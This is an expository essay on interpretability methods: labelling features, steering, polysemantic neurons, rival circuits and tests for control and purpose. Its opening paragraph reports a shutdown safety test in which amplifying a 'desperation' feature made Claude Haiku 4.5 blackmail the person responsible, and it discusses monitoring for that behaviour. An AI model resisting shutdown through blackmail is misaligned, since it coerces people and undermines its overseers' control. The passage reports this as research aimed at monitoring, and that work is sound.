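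They also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of just discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail the person, while strengthening the others did not. This is a single scenario, but it shows why someone monitoring a model for desperate behaviour would want to watch the feature that can cause it.

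### Labels that rest on other labels

Feature A gets its label from the features it feeds, but those features need labels too. If researchers label the hex-code features by looking at the text that activates them, those labels have the same problems as other activation-based labels. Ameisen and colleagues report making many such mistakes even in simple arithmetic. For example, they took one feature to represent sums ending in 5 because of the text that followed its activations in the examples. It actually fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature does promote answers ending in 5, so the label was right about its effect, but a feature for all such sums would also fire on 7 + 8. They could check this by testing every sum of two numbers below 100, but it isn't possible to test every sentence about a concept like desperation.

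Researchers can limit the problem by following the connections to the output, where a token such as "green" needs no interpretation. The hex-code question limited it in a similar way, because its result was a change in the model's answer.

For some features, no list of promoted words would be a good label. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and found that the logits rarely changed in a consistent way. The changes varied most for features involved in operations such as copying, where the model must find an earlier sequence of random words and repeat what came next. This makes sense, because a feature that helps with copying will promote "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in another. A useful label for it would name the operation without listing particular words.

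Even a correct downstream label describes only a causal role. The experiment shows that feature A contributes to hex codes, but not that this is A's function.

### Steering outside the normal range

Most of the evidence in this section comes from steering, often at strengths the model would never reach by itself. According to *Many Are My Names*, one reason to steer this strongly is that it can reveal an effect that doesn't show up when the feature is removed, because other features carry the same information. But the paper also acknowledges that strong steering takes the model outside its normal range, and that its own steering strength is a convention chosen to produce readable text.

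Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so they set features to negative multiples of their normal values. Features in a cross-layer transcoder are never negative when the model runs normally. Suppose that "green" has a logit of 10, "red" has a logit of 7, and a feature contributes 2 to "green". Removing the feature lowers "green" to 8, and the answer stays the same. Setting the feature to −1 times its normal value lowers "green" to 6, and the answer becomes "red". The steering experiment correctly shows that the feature supports "green", but the model does not need the feature to give that answer.

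Like patching, steering can work by a route the model doesn't normally use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies a model that keeps track of a changing state, and identifies where in the residual stream the model stores it. Adding a steering vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, so judging by the answers alone, it seemed to be changing the stored state. But the change it made was more than twice as large as the one needed to edit the state directly, and at most 13% of it, measured by squared length, was in the part of the stream where the model stores the state. Joshi and colleagues similarly conclude that steering in general finds a way to control the model's behaviour, which may not be a variable the model itself uses.

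Steering doesn't have to be extreme, though. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the size of the steered activations stayed between 0.91 and 1.10 times normal, about as much as it varies from one prompt to another. Equally large changes at the next token had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, whereas general disruption would probably have had similar effects at both tokens.

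The green features pass a version of this second check, since inhibiting A and inhibiting B had different effects on the same question. The hex answer also changed to the code for another colour rather than to nonsense, so it is reasonable to believe that the two features push in the directions Goel and colleagues describe. To find out how much they matter in normal use, researchers could gradually lower each one from its usual value to zero and measure the logits at every step. If the lead of "green" over "red" shrinks steadily as B falls, B supports "green" in normal use, even if the answer changes only once B is negative.

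## Whether a component has one function, and a behaviour one circuit

Saying that *the* function of feature A is to help with hex codes suggests that A does only one job, that it does the same job in every context, and that no rival account fits the evidence equally well. Any of these can be false while the others are true. A neuron might do two jobs, a head might do one thing with names and another with computer code, and two conflicting descriptions of a circuit might both pass every available test.

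### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

For years, most interpretability researchers doubted that each neuron does only one job. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 became the standard example of a *polysemantic* neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* cites similar evidence from language models, a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which each neuron in a small model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, and much of the field turned to learned features instead.

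Superposition seemed to explain why one neuron responds to several concepts. If a network with too few neurons puts features together only because they rarely interfere with each other, then which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and it makes little sense to ask what the neuron is for.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected much of this evidence, including some that Cammarata had helped to produce. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If neurons mix unrelated things because a network has too few of them, the smaller versions should have mixed more. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such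 as one neuron for many kinds of car.

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and the audit counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

The 90% figure counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have one job. A neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two jobs, but each of its poles counts as having one. The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and treats it as a rough guide.

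Some of the apparent mixing came from looking only at triggers. A tool that read only the preceding text reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, which was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In other cases, the training history connects the triggers. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each trigger grew out of the one before, though the mixture could easily seem arbitrary to someone who examined only the finished neuron.

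### Counting jobs by what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as at what makes them fire. A neuron affects the residual stream in a very restricted way:

neuron's addition to the stream = activation × w

Here w is a list of numbers that training fixes for that neuron. Whatever triggers the neuron, it can only add or subtract some multiple of w, so a neuron with many triggers may have a single effect. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer John. Judged by its effect, this neuron has one function, even though its triggers span computer security and scripture. An automated description of those triggers did not include "John".

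Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron could have two functions without ever contributing both concepts at once. For example, its output vector might point partly towards "John" and partly towards "boat", while later layers use only the "John" part in a passage about the Gospels and only the "boat" part in a passage about ships.

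Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came closer to counting a neuron's functions. They traced which earlier components drove a neuron in each context and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

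They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A language model given the description could distinguish text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

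These results mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this by showing that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied. testingthewaters replies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that one reason for doing interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A small average error on ordinary text could hide a large error in a rare situation, so the weak activations may matter more for safety than the 2.9% suggests.

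Even if every neuron had one job, the explanation of a behaviour might still be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active group of neurons untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons when that group is included, rather than 7.8%. These results don't test how many jobs each neuron has, which inneratom-ai plans to study next.

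A narrower behaviour can need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. The two results don't conflict, because controlling a choice between two verb forms is a much smaller task than reproducing everything the model predicts about the next word.

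The older view now looks too pessimistic. Researchers can reasonably start by looking for one job per neuron, as long as they check both signs, the weak activations and the effects before settling on a label.

### The same job in every context

Researchers usually study a component on one task, so a label may describe only what the component does on that task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to describe what one attention head in GPT-2 small does on all kinds of text. The head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name in the indirect-object task. It is hard to see from that task alone why training would keep such a head.

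Its behaviour on other text gives a reason. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers push the model to repeat "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In general, when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. This improves the model's predictions overall, because simple repetition is often wrong. In the indirect-object task, the correct answer happens to be a name that has already appeared, so the same operation does harm. (It also produces some of the compensation that follows an ablation.)

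To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. The reduced head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions. This description was unusually complete for its time, but it covers only one head in a small model. The unexplained 23.1% could come from a second function, or from a form of copy suppression that the test missed.

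The same component can also belong to several circuits. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found a circuit for each of ten operations that a transformer performs on strings of symbols, such as copying or reversing a string. Circuits for similar operations shared many components, and a circuit for one operation could partly perform another. The researchers could also combine circuits to perform more complex operations.

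A component shared between tasks may do the same thing in each, so sharing doesn't show that it has several jobs. But sharing does make labels such as "the reversal head" risky, because the name may reflect only which task someone studied first. On Cummins's account, a shared head has a function relative to each ability it helps to explain. On an account based on training, its function depends on how it affected the error across all the tasks together. The two accounts can give very different answers, as with the copy suppression head, which works against the right answer in the indirect-object task but helps in training as a whole.

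### Testing a circuit against the ideal

The phrase "the circuit for this behaviour" is similarly troublesome because it implies that there is only one. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed that an ideal circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, be where that behaviour is localised, and contain nothing unnecessary. They turned these criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research.

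Synthetic circuits, written into a model by hand, matched the ideal, while circuits discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The synthetic circuits serve as a control by showing that a real circuit can pass the tests. A circuit that fails is probably incomplete, too large or less separate from the rest of the model than its discoverers thought. Passing does not show that a circuit is unique, because a different one might also pass.

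### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

To find circuits first and interpret them afterwards, they did the following:

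1. List every possible circuit in the network and run each one by itself, with everything else removed. Keep those that answer correctly on all the test data. There were 85.
2. Label the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, working from the input to the output. Keep every set of labels that is consistent with the activations. There were about 536 sets per circuit on average.

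To start from an algorithm instead, they chose two ways of computing XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They tested each match by replacing an intermediate value with the one from another input, both in the algorithm and in the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. Both algorithms had matches with perfect accuracy, 159 in total.

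A simpler network shows how two circuits can both work. Its inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and it has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = a + b
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
h₃ = max(0, a − b)
h₄ = max(0, b − a)
output = ½ × (h₁ − 2h₂) + ½ × (h₃ + h₄)

An output above ¼ counts as 1. The first two neurons compute "at least one of a and b, but not both", and the other two compute "only a, or only b". Each pair by itself outputs ½ when the correct answer is 1 and 0 when the correct answer is 0, so each pair is a perfect circuit, but the two pairs use different algorithms.

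Labels can be ambiguous too. The activation of h₁ is 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0 as "on", h₁ is an OR gate, and if we count only 2, it is an AND gate. The choice restricts how we can label the neurons that h₁ feeds, which rules out many combinations of labels, but a great many remained in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

The simpler network uses both pairs, and an experimenter could show this by removing each pair in turn and then both together. The pairs conflict only if someone calls one of them *the* circuit. Some of the 85 circuits may be compatible in the same way. Others may differ by a single connection that doesn't affect the answers, since every circuit that passes counts separately. Conflicting labels for the same neurons are harder to reconcile.

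When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so large models that do many things may be more constrained than these results suggest. But size alone doesn't seem to reduce the number to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits.

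### When the map does the work

In the XOR search, each intermediate value had to correspond to particular neurons. Researchers often relax this requirement by using a reversible map to rewrite a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They then swap one of these variables, map the result back to activations and let the network continue. If the network gives the answer that an algorithm would give after the same swap, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. This approach is called causal abstraction. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed layer 8 direction, is a form of it that uses only linear maps.

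Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task if the map can be as complicated as we like. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and setting a layer's activations must be able to produce any output. The inputs must also be countable, as sentences are, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

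The indirect-object task is a rough example. Suppose the proposed algorithm first determines whether the names are in ABAB or ABBA order, then uses that order to choose an answer.

1. Each sentence produces a different activation. The map can therefore act as a lookup table that gives the order of the names for each activation.
2. The experimenter changes the order variable from ABBA to ABAB.
3. The map has to turn the new variables back into an activation that makes the network choose the other name. At least one such activation exists, so the table can include it.

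The answer changes exactly as the algorithm predicts, even if the network never computed the order of the names. The map contains the algorithm, and the network only stores the input and outputs the answer.

Sutter and colleagues found that maps like this can be learned in practice. They trained complex maps on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with small trained models that had never learned the task. A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore not evidence that a network implements an algorithm.

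### Choosing among accounts that fit

One reply is to allow only linear maps. These came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task, which is how a good test should behave. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't. A linear map can also work through a route the network doesn't use, as Makelov and colleagues argued about layer 8.

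Researchers can compare maps of different complexity instead of choosing one complexity limit in advance. In the same Pythia model, the most complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, while much simpler ones reached a perfect score only later. The simpler maps had the same capacity at every stage, so their improvement must reflect a change in the network. This improvement would be better evidence that training built the variable than any single score would be.

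Another reply is to demand predictions about new inputs. Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof does not guarantee that a map will work on inputs it was not built for. However, when they scored their trained maps on held-out examples, the random models still passed, so new sentences of the same kind are too weak a test. A better test uses the account to predict something different, as when Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary" or Goel and colleagues asked for a hex code. The XOR network allows few such tests because, apart from noise, it has only four inputs, and every surviving account gives the right answer for all of them. Language models offer many more chances to rule out rival accounts. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

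Preferring the simplest account does not always identify the correct one. In the XOR experiments, it left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra neuron should rule out an entirely different explanation. In the network with four hidden neurons, the two short accounts are equally simple but incomplete. The correct account includes both pairs and is the most complicated of the three. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an account to justify what it leaves out. Either short account would then fail, because removing the pair it omits lowers the output from 1 to ½, even though the final answer stays the same.

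Researchers can also accept several accounts and use whichever suits their purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Neurons, for example, can be useful without being the one correct unit of analysis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons chosen by their triggers and effects generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also report that steering models with these neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods.

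Accepting several accounts becomes risky when they imply different repairs. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the four-neuron network from computing XOR and believes that h₁ and h₂ are the circuit. If she deletes them, the network's answers won't change. Something similar may happen when developers try to remove dangerous information from a model. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

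## When an influence counts as reliable control

Researchers often say that a component controls something, for example that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Usually they mean only that changing the component changes the outcome. Engineers use the word more strictly. An open window affects a room's temperature, but a thermostat controls it, because it brings the room to a set temperature and keeps it there when the weather changes.

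If a component only affects a variable, a new influence on that variable will add to the component's own. If the component controls the variable, its output will change to oppose the new influence, and the variable will stay roughly where it was.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that some machines behave purposefully, and that we can analyse their behaviour as we do an animal's. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

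"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition to reach, even though somebody designed it for a purpose. A gun does not behave purposefully either, since people can fire it at random.

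Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this definition was vague, and used negative feedback to make it more precise. In negative feedback, the gap between an object's state and its goal causes the object to act in a way that shrinks the gap. For example, a torpedo that has drifted left of a ship steers right. If the corrections are too strong, the object overshoots by more each time. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

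A snake striking at a frog is a harder case. The strike is so fast that the snake's eyes probably can't guide it once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, but they also classed such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback. They seem to have meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point. It gets one before it strikes, but nothing corrects the strike if the frog then jumps.

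Wimsatt notes in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that the essay's critics mainly objected to its treating systems as black boxes. One difficulty with looking only at outward behaviour is that a torpedo can search for a ship when there is none to send it signals. Later versions of the idea avoid this by putting the goal inside the system, as a stored value that the system compares with what it senses.

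The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that explicit feedback accounts of purpose in biology have since fallen out of favour, though theories of how organisms maintain themselves often build on them. Supporters of the feedback accounts held that feedback explains how an animal keeps its temperature steady, while natural selection explains why animals have that feedback. So even a perfect test for control would not explain why the feedback exists, much as the lamp experiment identified the target of Wright's plankton but not the function of their behaviour.

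### Testing what a thermostat controls

A system can reach an end without controlling anything. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* takes an example from the psychologist William James, in which iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. The filings stop if we put a card in front of the magnet, but Romeo finds a way round a wall put between him and Juliet.

The psychologist William Powers made obstacles of this kind the basis of a general method. Powers's perceptual control theory holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values, and researchers find out which perceptions by using the test for the controlled variable. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, gives the steps, which are roughly these:

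1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Apply a disturbance that would change the variable if the system did not control it.
3. Compare the actual change with the expected one.
4. If they are about the same, the guess was wrong, so make another.
5. If every disturbance has much less effect than expected, the system controls the variable.

Suppose that a room is at 20 degrees without any heating, and that a cold night would cool it to 10. The owner sets a thermostat to 20. For every degree that the sensor reads below 20, the heater supplies enough heat to warm the room by 19 degrees. (Most household thermostats only switch the heater on and off, but a variable heater makes the arithmetic simpler.) The room's temperature T on the cold night is then

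T = 10 + 19 × (20 − T)

which gives T = 19.5. A disturbance that should have cooled the room by 10 degrees cooled it by 0.5, so the thermostat cancelled 95% of it. In general, for a system like this one,

change with control = change without control / (1 + gain)

The gain is the strength of the correction, here 19, and 10 / 20 = 0.5.

The expected change matters as much as the measured one. A room with very thick walls would also cool by only 0.5 degrees on a cold night, even without a heater. To rule this out, the owner can turn the thermostat off on a similar night and see whether the room cools by 10 degrees.

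The result fits both the guess that the thermostat controls the temperature of the room and the guess that it controls the temperature at the sensor, and it fits them equally well. To test which guess is right, the owner puts a small lamp beside the sensor. The lamp would warm the sensor by 3 degrees but is too weak to warm the room.

| Cold night | Room | Sensor | Warming by the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
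| Thermostat off | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Thermostat on | 19.5 | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Thermostat and lamp on | 16.65 | 19.65 | 6.65 |

Because the heater cuts back, the lamp warms the sensor by only 0.15 degrees instead of 3, and the room cools by 2.85 degrees. The thermostat therefore controls the temperature at the sensor, and normally keeps the room warm only because the sensor and the room are at the same temperature.

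Researchers have had to revise guesses about animals in the same way. One theory was that baseball fielders catch a ball by running so that it seems to travel in a straight line. Marken describes a 2004 study in which Shaffer and colleagues tested this on dogs catching Frisbees, whose flight is much less regular than a ball's. They filmed each Frisbee's path from the dog's point of view and found that it was not straight. Since the dogs were not keeping the path straight, the researchers proposed that the dogs control a series of shorter straight segments instead.

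### Why correlations mislead when something is under control

On mild nights the room is at 20 degrees and the heater is off, and on cold nights it is at 19.5 and the heater is running hard. Because more heating goes with a slightly colder room, someone who only watched the thermostat might wrongly conclude that the heater cools the room.

Marken found a similar mismatch when a participant used a computer mouse to keep a cursor on a target while a hidden disturbance pushed the cursor away. A model in which the cursor's position simply caused the hand movements explained at most 12% of their variation, while a feedback model explained 99%. According to an article in The Psychologist, one of the theory's main predictions is that input and output will have no reliable statistical relationship.

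People are also poor at recognising control by eye. In another of Marken's experiments, three figures moved around a screen, and Marken used a mouse to steer one of them along a chosen path. The mouse also moved the other two, but a different hidden disturbance acted on each figure, so only the chosen one followed the intended path. Six observers tried to identify it over 20 trials each. Four did no better than chance (one in three), and two were right on about 65% of trials. A computer program identifies the figure by finding the one whose path is least correlated with its own disturbance. The study is small, but the principle matters for networks because if a component controlled a variable well, the variable would hardly change, and a search for components whose activations track large changes could miss the component.

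### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing what a system's actions do, instead of disturbing their result. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size and water would flow past it. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The firm is therefore an agent on this definition, but the rock is not.

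Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese by moving right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

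P(cheese if it chooses right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Changing the ice or the usual place of the cheese can change the best choice:

| Chance of moving the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

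In the third row, the mouse does best by choosing left and hoping to slip. If it learns to switch sides whenever the better choice changes, its behaviour depends on what its choices lead to.

The test distinguishes variables from mechanisms. Variables are what happens on one trial: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanisms are the rules behind them: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese. An experimenter who picks up the mouse on one trial and puts it in the left square changes a variable, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. Changing the ice on every trial changes a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about. Ablation and activation patching change variables, since they set a component's value without changing the network's weights. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where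 an agent knows about some changes but not others when it chooses its policy.

Kenton and colleagues also show how to separate an end from a means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If nobody had recorded the cheese, the mouse's position would have looked like the end rather than the means. Without the lamp, the thermostat's owner would have made a similar mistake by recording only the temperature of the room.

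### When the system is fixed and its maker adapts

Suppose someone replaces the thermostat's heater with a cooler. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the cooler on, and the room gets colder. So the thermostat passes the test for the controlled variable but fails the adaptation test. However, if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone isn't.

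They say the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for the results of its actions. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network generally keeps behaving the same way when its actions start to have different effects. If developers retrained it in the changed environment, it would learn a different policy, so the training process passes the test even when the trained network fails.

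A network with fixed weights could still pass if it can learn from its inputs while it runs. For example, a network with a memory of recent trials might switch to the left after going right stops working. This would show that the network itself can adapt. A change of policy after retraining would not show this, because the training process made the change.

A failure to adapt is weaker evidence than a success. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. A real network might fail to respond because it could not detect the change or because the new situation was too unfamiliar.

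### Control inside a network

In one pass through a transformer or an image classifier like InceptionV1, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a component can't detect the effects of its own output and correct them before the pass ends. When researchers say that such a component controls an outcome, they should usually mean that it changes the outcome in the same way across many contexts.

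The compensation that follows an ablation can look like an exception. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from the middle of a network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, which in the thermostat example would leave about 30% of the disturbance. But a heater can also hold a room steady by measuring the temperature outdoors and supplying more heat on colder nights. Such a heater won't add heat when someone opens a window, because it doesn't measure the temperature of the room.

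The later layers have a similar limit. They can respond to what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, but not to anything that researchers add after them. If researchers lower the answer's score at the end of the pass, no component is left to raise it again. Even a layer that reads an error and corrects it runs only once per pass, so it cannot adjust its correction based on the result. "Compensation" is a better word for this than "control", unless there is evidence that the score returns to a particular value after several kinds of disturbance.

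The word "control" suits systems with a feedback loop. A recurrent network uses some of its activations as inputs at the next step, so a component can respond to its own earlier effects. A language model forms a loop through its text, because each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next. A robot or software agent forms a loop through its environment. A loop isn't enough for control, though, because feedback can also amplify errors. For example, when a language model repeats a phrase because it is already in the text, further repetition becomes more likely.

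Suppose the fruit sorter's camera also shows the storage bin, and one component sends more fruit to storage when the bin looks less than half full. The owner takes 100 apples out of a half-full bin. An hour later the bin is only 10 apples short, but when the owner repeats the experiment with the component disabled, it is still 100 short. This shows that the sorter controls how full the bin is and the component is part of the control loop. If the owner then puts a photograph of a half-full bin in front of the camera and the sorter stops refilling the real one, the controlled variable is how full the bin looks.

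Testing components one at a time can miss control that several of them share. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If we hold the critic fixed and change how actions affect the world, the actor's policy stays the same, because it depends only on the critic's predictions. The critic's only objective is to predict the reward correctly. Someone who modelled the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, but the two parts together steer the world towards states with high reward. Researchers who find no control in any single circuit should therefore also test groups of circuits and the whole network.

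These are the available tests from weakest to strongest, applied to the component that watches the storage bin:

| Test | Result in the fruit sorter | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Change the component on one input | One more apple goes to storage | The component affects sorting |
| Repeat this in many contexts | More fruit goes to storage under every kind of lighting | It has a stable influence |
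| Disturb the outcome in several ways, with the component on and off | The bin refills only when the component is on | The component helps to control how full the bin is |
| Separate the outcome from its rivals | A photograph of a half-full bin stops the refilling | The controlled variable is how full the bin looks |
| Change what the actions do, then retrain | With the gate reversed, the retrained network learns to refill the bin | The training process adapts to the effects of the network's actions |
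| Change what the actions do, without retraining | The fixed network notices that the gate is reversed and switches | The network itself adapts to those effects |

A system that passes a later test may still fail an earlier one. The mouse adapts to the ice over many trials, but it can't correct its position within a trial once it slips. The thermostat corrects its errors all night, but it can't regulate the temperature if a cooler replaces its heater. Researchers who report that a circuit "controls" something should therefore say which disturbances they applied and whether any of these changed the effects of the system's actions.

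## From what a heuristic controls to what it is for

Disturbing the fruit sorter can show that one of its components controls how full the storage bin looks to the camera. The owner might think the component is for keeping the bin stocked. The component may have persisted through training because a well-stocked bin raised the sorter's reward, the score that training is designed to increase. How full the bin looks, how full it is and how much reward the sorter gets are different variables, and anyone making a claim about the component's purpose has to choose among them.

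A blog post about how AI systems might acquire values, Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022), contains an argument for choosing a variable nearer than reward. It goes roughly like this:

1. Training keeps a heuristic because it raises reward.
2. The heuristic's machinery refers only to some nearer variable, such as winning at chess, and to what lies between that variable and the agent's actions.
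3. Its effect on the nearer variable is therefore steadier than its effect on reward.
4. So the nearer variable is the best summary of what the heuristic does, and we can treat it as the heuristic's purpose.

Chess suits the argument because good play is much the same whatever a player hopes to gain by winning. Suppose a program is rewarded for each win that a faulty server records, and the server records 60% of wins. The program wins 90% of its games with a certain heuristic and 40% without it. The heuristic adds 50 percentage points to the chance of winning and 0.6 × 50 = 30 points to the chance of reward. If the server starts recording only 20% of wins, the effect on reward falls to 10 points, but the effect on winning is still 50.

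In the post, an agent draws this inference about its own heuristics. Ruthenis gives the example of someone resting in an unfamiliar forest at night who hears crunching noises and is suddenly on guard without knowing why. If they work out that this reaction helps them avoid ambushes, they can also watch for strange smells and moving grass, camp away from noisy waterfalls, and ignore the noises in a forest without predators.

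An outside researcher could draw the same inference. Ruthenis suggests trying it on the bacterium *E. coli*, which can't plan or reflect. The researcher would map the bacterium's environment, identify its heuristics and work out what they jointly control. The researcher might do better than an agent studying itself, because the agent has to rely on its own model of the world, which may be wrong.

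### Working out a purpose from behaviour

The procedure in the post, put as instructions for a researcher, is roughly this:

1. Record when each heuristic fires, what it responds to, and which other heuristics fire with it or suppress it.
2. Run counterfactuals. Change the situation, see whether the heuristic fires, and see what happens if its action goes ahead.
3. Look for a downstream variable that the heuristic consistently brings close to one value. The variable and the value together are its target.
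4. Take two heuristics and look for a variable further downstream that they jointly keep close to one value. If there is one, treat it as the purpose of both.
5. Repeat step 4 with the new purposes until no more of them combine.

An agent would run the counterfactuals in its own model of the world. Ruthenis thinks people do this with moral thought experiments, because vividly imagining a situation can trigger the same reactions as being in it. A researcher can instead run the system on altered inputs and use the disturbance test for step 3.

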